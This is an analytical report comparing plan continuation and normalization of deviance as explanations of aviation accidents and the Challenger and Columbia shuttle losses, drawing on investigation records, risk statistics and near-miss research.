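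Researchers disagree even on how to define plan continuation. Rosser describes it as going on despite obvious cues to change the plan, while Orasanu and Martin say the cues are usually ambiguous or changing. At Little Rock, the cues were ambiguous at 11:34 and fairly obvious by 11:48, but the crew does not seem to have updated its understanding of the situation as they became clearer.

### What accident reports leave out

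The NTSB calculated that Flight 1420 could have stopped with about 700 feet of runway to spare if the spoilers had deployed and the crew had used less reverse thrust. In that case, probably nobody would have studied the crew's decision to land in the storm, even though it would have been the same decision.

The main objection to this research is that it began with accidents. An airplane cannot run off the end of a runway on landing unless its crew went on to land, so investigators will find a failure to go around in nearly every accident of this type, whether or not pilots are biased toward continuing. Suppose that 10,000 crews meet similar weather, and 1,000 divert safely while 9,000 continue and one of those crashes. Investigators who study only accidents would see that every crew that crashed had continued, but not that 8,999 others continued safely. Judging the decision requires comparing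 the crash rate of crews who continued with that of crews who diverted.

Orasanu and Martin conceded in a footnote that they had no way of knowing how often pilots continued in very similar circumstances without harm. Other evidence suggests that this happens often. An MIT radar study of flights into the Dallas area found that pilots flew into storm cells about twice as often as they went around them. The NTSB also accepted that some other crews might have continued toward Little Rock under the conditions at 11:47, but it thought others would have waited or gone elsewhere.

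The 1994 study compared its accidents with ordinary flights in a few respects. Of the 31 accident flights with a known schedule status, 17 (55 percent) were running late. In a sample of ordinary flights at the largest US airports, between 21 and 35 percent arrived late, even though the sample came from Decembers, when bad weather and holiday traffic make delays worse. If the true rate was 35 percent, a late flight was a little over twice as likely as a punctual one to be among the accidents. That fits the idea that time pressure matters. But 31 flights is a small number, most of them flew before the years in the comparison sample, and lateness might simply go along with other problems.

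Simulator studies avoid the selection problem because researchers can give every crew the same trouble and record what they do, whether or not it ends badly. In one NASA experiment, crews flew a full simulated trip and had to decide whether to shut down a malfunctioning engine. Captains who were flying took significantly longer to decide than captains whose first officers were flying, which supports the workload step of the explanation. This result may also be relevant to the 1994 study, in which the captain was flying in more than 80 percent of the accidents, compared with about half of ordinary flights. The NTSB declined to draw a conclusion from that difference.

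NASA researchers have also found that pilots vary considerably in how they judge risk, and that these judgments affect how willing they are to continue. This suggests that underestimating risk influences decisions beyond those described in accident reports.

Neither result shows that having a plan makes pilots reluctant to abandon it. The captains in the simulator were slow to decide about an engine, which is different from being unwilling to abandon a landing. A more direct test would give two groups of crews the same weather, fuel and workload, with one group already flying an approach and the other choosing a destination for the first time. If the first group chose to land much more often, the plan itself would be part of the reason. If both groups chose to land equally often, the problem would lie in how pilots in general judge storms, and "plan continuation" would describe what the Little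 Rock crew did without explaining it.

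## Which account explains the last decision before each shuttle was lost?

Normalization of deviance explains most of what NASA's managers did before both accidents. It explains less well why Thiokol's managers recommended against launching Challenger and then, after half an hour off the conference call, recommended launching. That reversal happened in one evening, under pressure, with the launch due the next morning. It looks more like plan continuation, although it doesn't fit that account neatly either.

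### The Challenger teleconference

On January 27, 1986, NASA called off that day's Challenger launch because of high crosswinds and rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning. Forecasters expected the temperature to fall to about 22°F overnight and reach only 26°F by launch time. In Utah, Robert Ebeling called a meeting of Thiokol's engineers, who were adamant that this was far colder than anything they had data for.

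NASA had finished its formal review of the flight 12 days earlier and had no procedure for reopening a review the night before a launch. At 8:45 p.m., 34 people at Thiokol, Marshall and Kennedy Space Center began a teleconference. According to testimony collected by the Rogers Commission, Boisjoly argued that cold O-rings would seal more slowly, and compared it to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The backup ring had a good chance of sealing only in the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, and he feared that the cold would delay sealing past that point. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

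Marshall's managers objected to the recommendation. Mulloy said the data did not change the existing rationale for flying. George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection. Someone pointed out that hot gas had also got past a primary ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the colder flight had left much more soot between the rings, and that the soot was blacker. When asked to put numbers on his concern, he said he couldn't.

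Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster program, at first backed the engineers. At about 10:30 he asked for five minutes off the line, but the break lasted about thirty. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint on a pad for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Each stopped when he felt that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and one other manager then made the decision without the engineers.

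Kilminster came back on the line at about 11:00 and read out a recommendation to launch. He said the effects of temperature were a concern but the data were inconclusive. Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The call ended at 11:15.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, went on arguing for a delay. Around 11:30, Mulloy and Reinartz phoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, to tell him that rough seas might keep ships from recovering the boosters. They did not mention the O-rings. Aldrich later testified that he had not known of Thiokol's objections, as did the launch director and two other senior officials.

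### Columbia in orbit

Columbia launched on January 16, 2003. The next morning, engineers reviewing film of the launch saw that a large piece of debris from the fuel tank had hit the left wing. No camera had a clear view of the impact, and the engineers had never seen such a large piece hit an orbiter so late in its climb. Their chairman, Bob Page, asked a shuttle manager to look into having the military photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted this as the first of three requests, none of which succeeded. The New York Times (2003) reported that a top official at NASA headquarters also turned down an Air Force surveillance agency's offer of help.

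By the afternoon of January 17, before anyone had analyzed the foam strike, shuttle managers had decided that it was not a safety issue and that nobody needed to work on it over the holiday weekend. Boeing's engineers worked on it anyway. They used Crater, a program for estimating damage to the orbiter's tiles, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the debris in the tests the program was based on. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The engineers discounted that result, partly because the program usually overestimated the damage from small debris.

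The Mission Management Team, which ran the flight, met five times in 16 days, although the rules required it to meet daily. On January 21 its chair, Linda Ham, said of the foam that "there is not much we can do about it". She was more interested in whether NASA's reason for continuing to fly after earlier foam losses was sound. If it wasn't, NASA would have to delay the next mission, which Ham was also helping to manage.

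Three days later, Don McCormack told the team there might be significant tile damage, but the analysis showed no risk of a burn-through. Spaceflight Now reported that Ham asked whether this meant replacing a tile, and McCormack answered by talking about repairs between flights. The engineers studying the strike still wanted pictures, but they had left out a slide saying so, and none of them spoke up when Ham asked whether anyone had anything to add. Columbia broke apart during re-entry on February 1, killing all seven people aboard.

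### Proving that it is unsafe

Normally a contractor had to show that its part of the shuttle was ready to fly. Lund told the Commission that on the night of the teleconference "the roles kind of switched". Thiokol's people were trying to prove to Marshall that the motor would not work, and they couldn't. Lund said he did not realize this until several days later.

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome depends on the burden of proof. Suppose, with invented figures, that engineers can say only that the chance of disaster is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 5, and that NASA would accept a risk of up to 1 in 100. If the engineers have to show that the launch is safe, the shuttle stays on the ground, because the risk might be 1 in 5. If they have to show that it is unsafe, the shuttle flies, because the risk might be 1 in 1,000.

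Boisjoly could not have met the second standard even with much better data. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to him that if he had proved that the cold seals would fail, the proof would have been wrong, because five of them did not fail.

The same thing happened the next morning over ice on the launch pad. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, could not predict where the ice would go when the engines lit. John Peller, a Rockwell vice president, recalled telling NASA that the company could not prove the launch was safe, which NASA normally asked it to do. NASA's director of shuttle engineering did not take this as advice against launching. The Commission thought NASA appeared to be requiring Rockwell to prove that launching was unsafe, but it also found Rockwell's recommendation ambiguous and ruled out ice as a cause of the accident.

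With Columbia already in orbit, the burden of proof fell on the engineers who wanted pictures. Managers cancelled Kennedy's request and apologized to the Defense Department because the engineers had not gone through "proper channels". They asked the analysts in Houston to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for images without telling them how. Spaceflight Now reported that officials later said they had not requested satellite images because there was no safety-of-flight issue, but the analysts needed the images to find out whether there was one.

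The reversed burden of proof fits both accounts. A flight crew on approach also needs a reason to turn back but not to land. The accounts differ over why continuing was the default. Under plan continuation, it was because the countdown or mission was already under way, and under normalization of deviance, it was because reviewers had been declaring the problem acceptable for years.

### The case for a decision made in the moment

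The forecast for Challenger's last launch was 27 degrees below the coldest seal temperature on any earlier flight, and NASA and Thiokol had about half a day to decide what to do about it. Mulloy worried that a 53°F limit might keep the shuttle on the ground until April. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their position, at Marshall's urging, to accommodate their customer. In *Ethical Decisions*, Boisjoly blames the meeting that the managers held off the line and calls it an unethical way to make the decision.

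Thiokol's managers knew the same history at 11:00 as at 10:30, so the history alone cannot explain why they changed their minds. Hardy had said that he would not launch over Thiokol's objection, so Challenger would probably have stayed on the pad the next morning if Thiokol had kept objecting.

There is also a case for plan continuation with Columbia, though it is weaker than with Challenger. The foam strike was unusually large, and Ham had the next launch to prepare for, with no slack left in the space station schedule. If nothing could be done about the wing, continuing the mission was the only plan available.

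### The Board's case for history

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board argued that definitions of risk had shaped both outcomes before the last decisions began. Engineers had no good data on cold O-rings or on foam hitting a wing because NASA had classed both problems as minor and spent its money on other problems. During the teleconference, Mulloy repeatedly answered Thiokol's warning with the reasons Thiokol itself had given for flying before. Ham kept saying that foam was a matter of maintenance between flights. Three months earlier, she and several others who were now running Columbia's mission had attended the review that accepted the rationale for flying despite the foam problem. Calling this strike a danger would have meant contradicting that review.

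This is the better explanation of why the engineers had no numbers to offer when managers asked for them. But past reviews seem to have made a launch likely, not certain. Thiokol's engineers and two of its vice presidents shared that history, and they recommended against launching.

### Five tests

The five questions below are this report's own synthesis, not an established method. The answer to each should depend on which account is right.

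| Question | Answer expected from normalization of deviance | Answer expected from plan continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Did the standard move between operations? | Yes | No, only the situation changed |
| Would a newcomer holding the original standard have stopped? | Yes, but a newcomer who had learned the current standard would have gone on | Yes, and so would a newcomer who had learned the current standard |
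| Did past successes or the present plan supply the reason to go on? | Past successes | The present plan |
| Was there time to reconsider? | Perhaps plenty, but it made little difference | Usually not much |
| Did the deciders see themselves departing from a standard? | No | Sometimes |

The standards for O-ring erosion and foam had both shifted over the years before these flights. It is harder to say whether the standard for cold had, because the two sides disagreed about what it was. McDonald understood that the motor was supposed to be qualified between 40 and 90°F. Mulloy said the 40-degree limit applied to the propellant's average temperature, which was 55°F. McDonald called this "asinine", since so much propellant would hardly cool in a few hours of extreme cold. Mulloy thought Thiokol was changing the standard by proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. So the problem with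 cold looks like an unclear rule rather than one that had gradually changed.

The standard for judging Columbia's foam strike may have shifted even during the flight. A contractor's manager first classed the strike as "out-of-family". Three days later a log entry described the debris as similar in size to the foam that came off in October 2002, which the Board read as an early attempt to treat the strike as almost familiar. The October foam had hit a booster, though, rather than the wing, where Columbia was struck.

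A newcomer who held the original standards would have stopped both flights, but also most of the flights before them, including those on warm days, so this comparison does little to explain the last decision in particular. A more useful comparison is with someone who had learned the current standard, which was roughly that damage was acceptable if it stayed within past experience. Thiokol's engineers had learned that standard. They proposed a limit of 53°F, the temperature of the flight on which heat first reached a backup ring, so even they were willing to fly again in conditions that had already damaged the seals. Boisjoly told the Commission he had been comfortable flying in normal circumstances, "normal being within the data base we had."

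Even by that looser standard, 26°F was too cold. The foam strike was also outside past experience, as the Board pointed out. In both cases managers went past the standard that normalization had produced, which counts against normalization as the whole explanation. Its defenders could answer that every change in the standard happens because someone accepts something slightly worse than before, and that these two decisions would have been the next steps.

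NASA had once treated a debris strike differently. In December 1988, when film showed debris hitting Atlantis during launch, Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage on the second day with a camera on the robot arm. Atlantis landed with 707 dents and one tile missing. Columbia had no arm on its last flight, so its crew would have needed a spacewalk to look at the damaged area. Still, managers wanted to see the damage in 1988 but not in 2003, as one would expect if the standard had moved. However, the 1988 flight came less than three years after Challenger, when people were probably unusually alert.

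The stated reasons for going on relied largely on past successes. Mulloy objected that the shuttle had flown 24 times under the existing launch rules. Thiokol's final rationale was that the primary ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far, and that the backup would seal if it didn't. Schedule also appears in the record, most famously in the remark attributed to Mulloy, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Mulloy testified that he might have used some of those words, but thought that only people in the room with him at Kennedy had heard them. Mason said Marshall's comments had not made much difference to his thinking.

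Ham's reasons are harder to sort out. After the January 21 meeting she reread the rationale from the October review and wrote to her boss, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". In Vaughan's account, people sincerely believe that an anomaly is safe, whereas Ham appears to have recognized that the argument for safety was weak. But she seems to have concluded that the next launch needed a better argument, not that Columbia was in danger. She had said in the meeting that foam of that density wouldn't do any damage. She may have kept believing this after she stopped trusting the rationale, which would suggest that the belief no longer depended on any particular analysis.

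There was time to reconsider in both cases. When the teleconference ended, the planned Challenger launch was more than ten hours away, and NASA could have postponed it, as it had earlier that day because of the wind. This is a problem for the plan-continuation account, since managers who found it hard to give up a launch plan that night would presumably have found it hard at lunchtime too. They seem to have given it up easily when the wind exceeded a limit they recognized. The comparison isn't perfect, because the wind delayed the launch by one day and a 53°F rule might have delayed it by months.

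Columbia's managers met five times in about two weeks and could have asked for pictures at any of those meetings, whereas pilots in a storm can get too busy to think about alternatives. Ham's belief that nothing could be done may have made reconsidering seem pointless, but it was untested. The Board later described a repair or rescue that might have brought the crew home, and Spaceflight Now reported that misjudging the strike had virtually eliminated the chance of either. Before the Board published its report, the journalist Tim Furniss had written that it was unknown whether images would have changed the outcome.

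The NASA managers who made these decisions mostly did not see themselves as departing from a standard. General Kutyna, a member of the Commission, asked Mulloy why he hadn't taken the matter higher. Kutyna said that if he had just argued with Boeing for two hours about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would at least mention it to the pilot. Mulloy answered that he had told Reinartz and the director of Marshall, that the launch broke no launch rule and needed no waiver, and that it was a matter for his level of management. Vaughan argues that people at NASA who had followed all the rules were convinced they had done everything possible to assure safety. During Columbia's flight, managers did notice one departure, Kennedy's request for pictures, and promised to prevent anything like it from happening again. McDonald, however, clearly thought a standard was at stake. He told the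 NASA managers he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a launch outside the motor's qualified range.

### What the tests can separate

The tests separate the people involved more clearly than they separate the accidents. Normalization of deviance fits Mulloy and Hardy, who held the same view of the seals all evening, based on earlier flights and tests, and saw no rule against launching. It also fits Columbia's managers, who reasoned in much the same way for two weeks. Thiokol's four managers are different because they changed their position within the evening, too quickly for the standard to drift. But they also differ from the crew of Flight 1420, who never decided to stop, because Thiokol first recommended against launching and then withdrew the recommendation. Giving in to a customer describes that reversal at least as well as plan continuation does.

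The tests cannot show which reason mattered most to someone who had several. Lund's reasons included a history of safe flights, an unhappy customer and a superior asking him to think like a manager, and he himself may not have known which mattered most.

Investigators also gathered nearly all of this evidence after the disasters. *NASA Cultures*, the section of NASA's history volume that includes a chapter by Vaughan, warns against the "luxuries of retrospection", in which every bad decision leads visibly to the accident. Hindsight affects the Challenger evidence more. Most evidence about the teleconference is testimony from people who had reason to worry about blame, and they disagreed on basic points. McDonald testified that NASA had directed Thiokol to reassess its data, while Mulloy said Thiokol itself had asked for the break. The launch director said he would not have launched below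 53°F if he had known of the limit, which is easy to believe, but he said it after seven people had died. For Columbia there are emails, logs and meeting transcripts from before anyone knew how the flight would end, so the answers about Ham and her team are more reliable.

Hardy testified that the teleconference was not unusual and that many earlier readiness issues had led to similar discussions. But the Board called it unprecedented to reconsider a flight's risk the night before launch. If Hardy was right, NASA may have overruled or persuaded worried engineers before many flights that landed safely, and nobody would have had much reason to investigate those conversations.

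## Why do risks that end without harm become easier to accept?

Risks that end without harm become easier to accept because people count each safe outcome as evidence that the risk was small, though it is usually much weaker evidence than it feels. Plan continuation can grow into normalization of deviance in the same way. A crew presses on through a storm and lands safely, and at the next storm they remember that it worked. If they had diverted, they would have learned nothing about whether landing was safe. So until they crash, nearly all their experience of pressing on is of landing safely.

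### What a clean record can prove

The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger's last launch. If every flight had the same chance p of disaster, independent of the other flights, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would be (1 − p)^24. That chance falls to one in twenty when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or about 11.7 percent. By that standard, 24 safe flights were good evidence against a failure rate of one in eight but not against one in ten.

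Between Challenger and Columbia's final mission, the shuttle flew 87 times without a loss. The same calculation gives an upper bound of about 3.4 percent on the risk of loss per flight, or one flight in 30. That is still far higher than anyone would accept for an airliner.

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report, Richard Feynman reported that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, and managers at 1 in 100,000. He compared both estimates with the record of solid-fuel rockets, which had failed 121 times in nearly 2,900 flights. Because that count included the early failures of new designs, he thought 1 in 50 was a fairer rate for mature rockets. He also thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. A shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, which doubles the risk.

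| Chance of losing the shuttle on one flight | Where the figure comes from | Chance of 24 safe flights in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 25 | Two boosters, each failing 1 time in 50 | 37.5% |
| 1 in 50 | Two boosters, each failing 1 time in 100 | 62% |
| 1 in 100 | NASA's working engineers | 79% |
| 1 in 100,000 | NASA's managers | 99.98% |

A shuttle with a 1-in-25 chance of failing on each flight would still have had better than a one-in-three chance of reaching January 1986 without a loss. The 24 safe flights also did little to settle the argument between the engineers and the managers, because they were only about 1.27 times as likely on the managers' estimate as on the engineers'. Someone who at first found the two estimates equally plausible should have come to favor the managers' by 56 to 44. To support a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 from flights alone, at the same level of confidence,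 NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss.

NASA's managers said that crewed spaceflight relied on engineering judgment rather than numerical probability, and they did not claim to have calculated their figure from the flight record. Feynman pointed out that they still justified this approach by citing the program's past "high degree of mission success".

The calculation so far favors NASA because it is based only on whether the shuttle came back. Seven of the 24 flights had returned with heat damage in the joints between booster segments. The sample for estimating how likely such damage was to destroy a shuttle is just those seven flights, which raises the upper bound to about 35 percent. No shuttle had launched with seals below 53°F, so there is no sample for estimating that risk.

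### Ten percent at a time

A clean record can also change the standard people use to judge the next risk. Suppose a group accepts any anomaly that is no more than 10 percent worse than the worst one it has survived. If each new anomaly is the full 10 percent worse, the tenth is 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times as severe as the original. Each approver sees the same 10 percent increase, but if the part breaks at 2.5 times the original severity, the first nine approvals are harmless and the tenth leads to disaster.

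This is simpler than what happened to the O-rings, where the deepest erosion in the joints between booster segments came first. The shuttle's main engines are a better example. Feynman examined them to find out whether the O-rings were a special case, and he found that the rules for the engines' turbine blades had loosened in much the same way.

NASA seems to have started with the FAA's rule for certifying aircraft engines, which required two sample engines to each run without failure for twice as long as the engine would run in service. NASA then applied the rule to separate parts, because it kept replacing parts within each engine. The FAA counted a cracked blade as a failure, which left some extra safety because a blade can run for a while between cracking and breaking. NASA found cracks in many blades of one fuel pump, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power,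 and set the limit for all such blades at 1,375 seconds.

The running-time limit no longer had a safety factor of two. NASA argued that a limit of 1,375 seconds was still cautious, because one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack and half of that was 1,900. But two other turbines that had run for at least 3,800 seconds had 17 cracked blades between them, and later tests found cracks as early as 1,150 seconds. In the end, the program counted only a completely broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed.

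Feynman did not call this last step wrong, since inspectors could look for cracks between flights, and if cracks always grew slowly, replacing blades was only maintenance. But he asked how anyone knew that cracks always grew slowly, when the evidence was three engines that had run for about 3,000 seconds with a few cracked blades.

### When success is good evidence

Learning from success can be reasonable. Airlines trust an engine type partly because it has flown millions of hours, and engineers often start with a strict limit and relax it when they know more. Learning from success is justified when people understand what causes an anomaly and have measured how far it is from doing harm, in conditions like those they expect next. Experience without this understanding can still help, but the less risk people are willing to accept, the more experience they need.

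O-ring erosion seemed to meet these requirements. Before Challenger, officials noted that erosion on an earlier flight had reached one third of the ring's radius, while a ring in a test had not failed until it was cut a full radius deep. They called this "a safety factor of three." Feynman disagreed, using a bridge as a comparison. Engineers may design a bridge to hold three times its expected load, to allow for weak materials or unexpected traffic. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge doesn't have a safety factor of three. Its design has failed, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all.

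His objection depends on the engineers not knowing why the crack formed. If they had known exactly what determined the depth of erosion, they could have predicted how deep it would go next time and relied on a threefold margin. They had a formula, but they had fitted it to data on a similar material, and some of the measurements were twice what it predicted. The erosion also depended on the strength of a jet of gas passing through holes in the putty, which nobody could predict.

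Feynman compared flying with eroded seals to playing Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board replied that the comparison can be made only in hindsight, since someone playing Russian roulette knows that death may be imminent. People at NASA believed they understood the problem and had fixes on the way, and each decision seemed correct on its own.

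That is a fair account of their state of mind, but it makes the rule about when to trust success hard to apply, because the people who judge whether they understand an anomaly are the same people who have been flying with it. A better test is whether their predictions hold. The calculated maximum for erosion had failed this test by June 1985, when engineers found a nozzle ring eroded to nearly twice that amount. Managers blamed a faulty leak check and went on flying.

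Feynman thought the group that tested the shuttle's flight software treated errors the right way. A separate team tried to break each new version, as a suspicious customer would. In all the programming changes ever made, testing had found an unexpected error only about six times, and each time the programmers treated it as very serious and studied where it came from. They had more reason to be complacent than the booster engineers did, but they did not take a caught error as proof that the system worked. Managers had recently suggested cutting back the testing, arguing that it was unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history.

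### How people read a near miss

Experiments suggest that most people treat a near miss much as they treat a success. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students, as well as NASA employees and contractors, to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure, depending on the version. People rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, and both ratings differed significantly from the rating after a failure.

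In a second set of studies, Dillon and Tinsley had people operate a simulated Mars rover and choose between a riskier and a safer course. Everyone saw data on how often the wheels failed, but only one of the two groups also read a paragraph describing earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier course more often.

Accepting a risk more easily after it ends without harm could be rational, since someone who doesn't know how often a near miss turns into an accident should take some comfort from each one that doesn't. But the rover's operators already had the failure data, and the results suggest that they felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the odds. Dillon and Tinsley suspected that the feeling came from association and the estimate from following rules, which would explain how one could change without the other. If so, giving an engineer a better probability estimate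 may not change how safe the engineer feels.

Experts also seem to accept risks more easily after escaping harm. In a later pair of experiments by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin, summarized by Newswise, members of the public and specialists in risk and natural disasters decided how much flood insurance to buy and whether to flee a hurricane. In both groups, people who had escaped harm by chance bought less insurance, sometimes none, and were less willing to evacuate. Pilots may respond similarly. Dolan (2019) reported on a study in which pilots judging past flights interpreted events that led to a close call much like events that turned out well.

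How people see a near miss affects how careful they are afterward. In *Close encounters*, Dillon distinguishes near misses that people see as a disaster avoided from those they see as a disaster that almost happened. Seeing a disaster avoided makes the system look resilient and leads people to take fewer precautions. Focusing on the harm that nearly occurred counteracts this by making the system look vulnerable. That view seems mostly to return people to about the level of caution they would have had without a near miss, so it may only cancel the false reassurance.

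These experiments asked people what they would do in imaginary situations, and the effects of real experience are less consistent. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a study of agricultural students in Ireland, reviews mixed findings from research on farmers. In several studies a near miss made farmers more careful, sometimes only for a while, and in others it made them feel more in control and more willing to take risks.

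Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied how US airlines responded to accidents and near misses, using records from 1990 to 2007. According to a summary from Georgetown University's McDonough School of Business, the study was based on the idea that success leads organizations to settle into routines and stop looking for improvements. The researchers found that airlines became safer after accidents, whether their own or other companies', and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without clear signs of danger. Normalization would most easily grow from those last events, since nobody has to explain them.

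### Slow change and bad news

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, studied how people respond when someone else's behavior gets worse over time. They showed 330 people pictures of jars of pennies and had them approve or question another person's estimates of how much money was inside. In some versions the estimates drifted away from the truth gradually, and in others they changed abruptly. Across four experiments, people were less likely to object when the change was gradual.

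It would be unwise to rely on this result alone, because Francesca Gino later faced allegations of falsifying data. Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025, though she denies wrongdoing. The Harvard Crimson (2023) reported that Bazerman and five other co-authors had begun publishing the raw data from her past studies. The penny-jar paper was not among the four papers that started the case.

A separate team, without Gino, found a related result when it studied people's own cheating. Participants earned money for solving problems and could overstate how many they had solved. For some, the reward for cheating started small and grew. The others could not cheat until the last round, when the reward was $2.50 a problem. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* reports that people in the gradual group cheated at twice the rate of the others. About 30 percent of the people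 who could cheat only in the last round did so, according to *How unethical behavior becomes habit*, an article that Gino co-wrote about this and other research.

Both experiments fit the everyday meaning of normalization of deviance, where people skip a rule slightly more each month, better than they fit the booster seal case. The penny-jar "auditors" may simply have failed to notice small changes, whereas Thiokol's engineers measured erosion to the thousandth of an inch. The engineers also weren't cheating.

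Bad results can also push people to put more into a failing course of action, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) tested this with 240 business students. Some of them chose which of two company divisions should get $10 million for research. All of them then learned how the chosen division had done over the following years and had $20 million more to divide. Those who had chosen a division and seen it fail gave it about $13 million on average. The other students gave the chosen division roughly $8 million to $9 million, including those who saw it fail but had not chosen it.

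So escalation needed both failure and personal responsibility, and people seem to have been defending their own decision. Normalization needs neither. Reviewers who joined the shuttle program after the first erosion could accept it as readily as those who had been there, because they inherited a record of flights that had gone well. As a rough test, if replacing the person who made the original decision changes what the group does, escalation was probably at work, but if the replacement reads the file and agrees, the group had probably normalized the problem.

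The distinction can fail when it is unclear whether a result was bad news. When a shuttle landed safely with an eroded O-ring, the ring had not met the design standard, but the flight had succeeded. An engineer who had recommended the launch and privately saw the erosion as a failure might have defended the seals to justify that recommendation, as in Staw's account, while citing past successes.

### Pressing on as usual practice

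Pilots fly so often that they get more chances than shuttle managers did to learn the wrong lesson from success. Orasanu and Martin write that crews who have got away with handling a risky situation a certain way expect it to work again, and usually it does. They call this "frequency gambling", a term from the psychologist James Reason, and give the example of landing at airports where the weather is often bad, as in Alaska. They cite research on midair collisions, which tend to involve experienced pilots who had stopped scanning the sky after many flights without incident. Sim Sitkin, whom they also cite, argued that people who have had only good experiences have no baseline for telling when things are getting worse.

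In the MIT radar study of storms near Dallas–Fort Worth, Dale Rhoda and Margo Pawlak (1999) found that pilots usually flew through the storm cells they met. They were more likely to do so when they were close to the airport, running more than 15 minutes late, flying in the dark, or following another airplane. The effect of following another airplane looks like crews learning from each other's success within minutes. When one airplane gets through safely, the next crew has a reason to go too. Sometimes it is a good reason, since the crew ahead may report a smooth ride. But storms change quickly, so one safe passage is weak evidence that the next will be safe.

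Rhoda and Pawlak measured what pilots did over a limited period, so their study can't show whether pilots had gradually come to fly into more storms or had always flown into as many.

Landing approaches allow a clearer comparison between what crews do and a written rule. Airlines require an airplane to be "stable" by a set height, often 1,000 feet, meaning on the right path, at about the right speed, with its flaps and landing gear set. If it isn't, the crew must abandon the approach and go around. The Flight Safety Foundation spent several years studying why crews so often don't. Its project reported in 2017 that about 3.5 to 4 percent of approaches were unstable and that crews continued about 97 percent of those to a landing.

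A pilot who flies 300 approaches a year would then see ten or twelve unstable ones and go around from one of them about every three years. Nearly all the others would land without incident, and the pilot would probably stop thinking of the stable-approach rule as a limit. The Foundation's researchers found that many pilots considered the criteria unrealistic and saw little risk in continuing, and that managers often did little about violations.

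The project recommended revising the criteria so that crews would take them seriously. This could look like official normalization, since NASA also changed its standards openly and in writing. If the cases differ, it is probably in the evidence. Airlines record huge numbers of approaches and can compare how close stable and unstable ones come to running off a runway. Crews can learn to ignore rules when one is stricter than safety requires, and relaxing that rule might leave them safer. But the comparison has to come before the change and include the landings that went wrong.

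### Two pilots at Bedford

On the night of May 31, 2014, a Gulfstream business jet ran off the end of a runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, and burned, killing all seven people aboard. The pilots had left on the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still while an airplane is parked in the wind, so they could not raise the nose. They would have discovered the lock was on before takeoff if they had moved each control through its full range, as the checklist required.

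The NTSB found from the airplane's recorded data that these two pilots had skipped a complete control check before 98 percent of their previous 175 takeoffs. The habit had never hurt them, presumably because they had released the lock every other time. By the same arithmetic as for the shuttle, 175 safe takeoffs show only that the check would have prevented a crash less than about 1.7 percent of the time. The check is meant to catch faults much rarer than that. The pilots had also flown together for years, so neither regularly flew with another colleague who might have asked about the skipped checks.

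Other crews skipped the check too, though far less often. After the accident, the National Business Aviation Association collected data on 143,756 business flights and found that crews had made no check before about 2 percent of them and only a partial check before about 16 percent, which is some 25,000 takeoffs without a complete check.

A habit built up over many flights created the danger, but the crew lost their last chance to escape it by continuing the takeoff for a few seconds too long, which is an example of plan continuation. During the takeoff roll, one of the pilots said that the lock was on. The NTSB calculated that the crew could still have stopped on the pavement if they had abandoned the takeoff within about 11 seconds of that remark. They didn't brake for about ten seconds and took roughly four more to reduce power, probably because they were trying to free the controls while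 the airplane accelerated.

### Drift without a decision

Nobody at Bedford seems to have decided that the control check was unnecessary, at least not in the way NASA's reviewers decided that erosion was acceptable. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered an explanation that doesn't require such a decision. He described people at work as moving within three boundaries. Beyond the first the organization goes broke, beyond the second the work becomes too much for the staff, and beyond the third it becomes unsafe. Managers push away from the first and workers push away from the second, so practice moves toward the third unless something pushes back.

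People often can't see the safety boundary until they cross it. Rasmussen thought that layers of protection made this worse, because breaching one layer has no visible effect while the others hold. The Gulfstream's gust lock was one such layer. It was meant to keep the throttles from moving far enough for takeoff, but the NTSB found that they could move much farther than the designers intended. The control check was another layer, and skipping it had no visible effect as long as the pilots released the lock.

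Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organizational researcher, described a similar process in *Friendly Fire* (2000), a study of how two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. He called it "practical drift", the slow separation of local practice from written procedure. Orders required fighters to sweep the no-fly zone before any other aircraft entered it, but the helicopters had long been going in first because it suited their work. The fighter pilots did not expect friendly helicopters to be there. Each group had gradually departed from the orders in ways that made sense for its own work, while assuming that the others still followed them.

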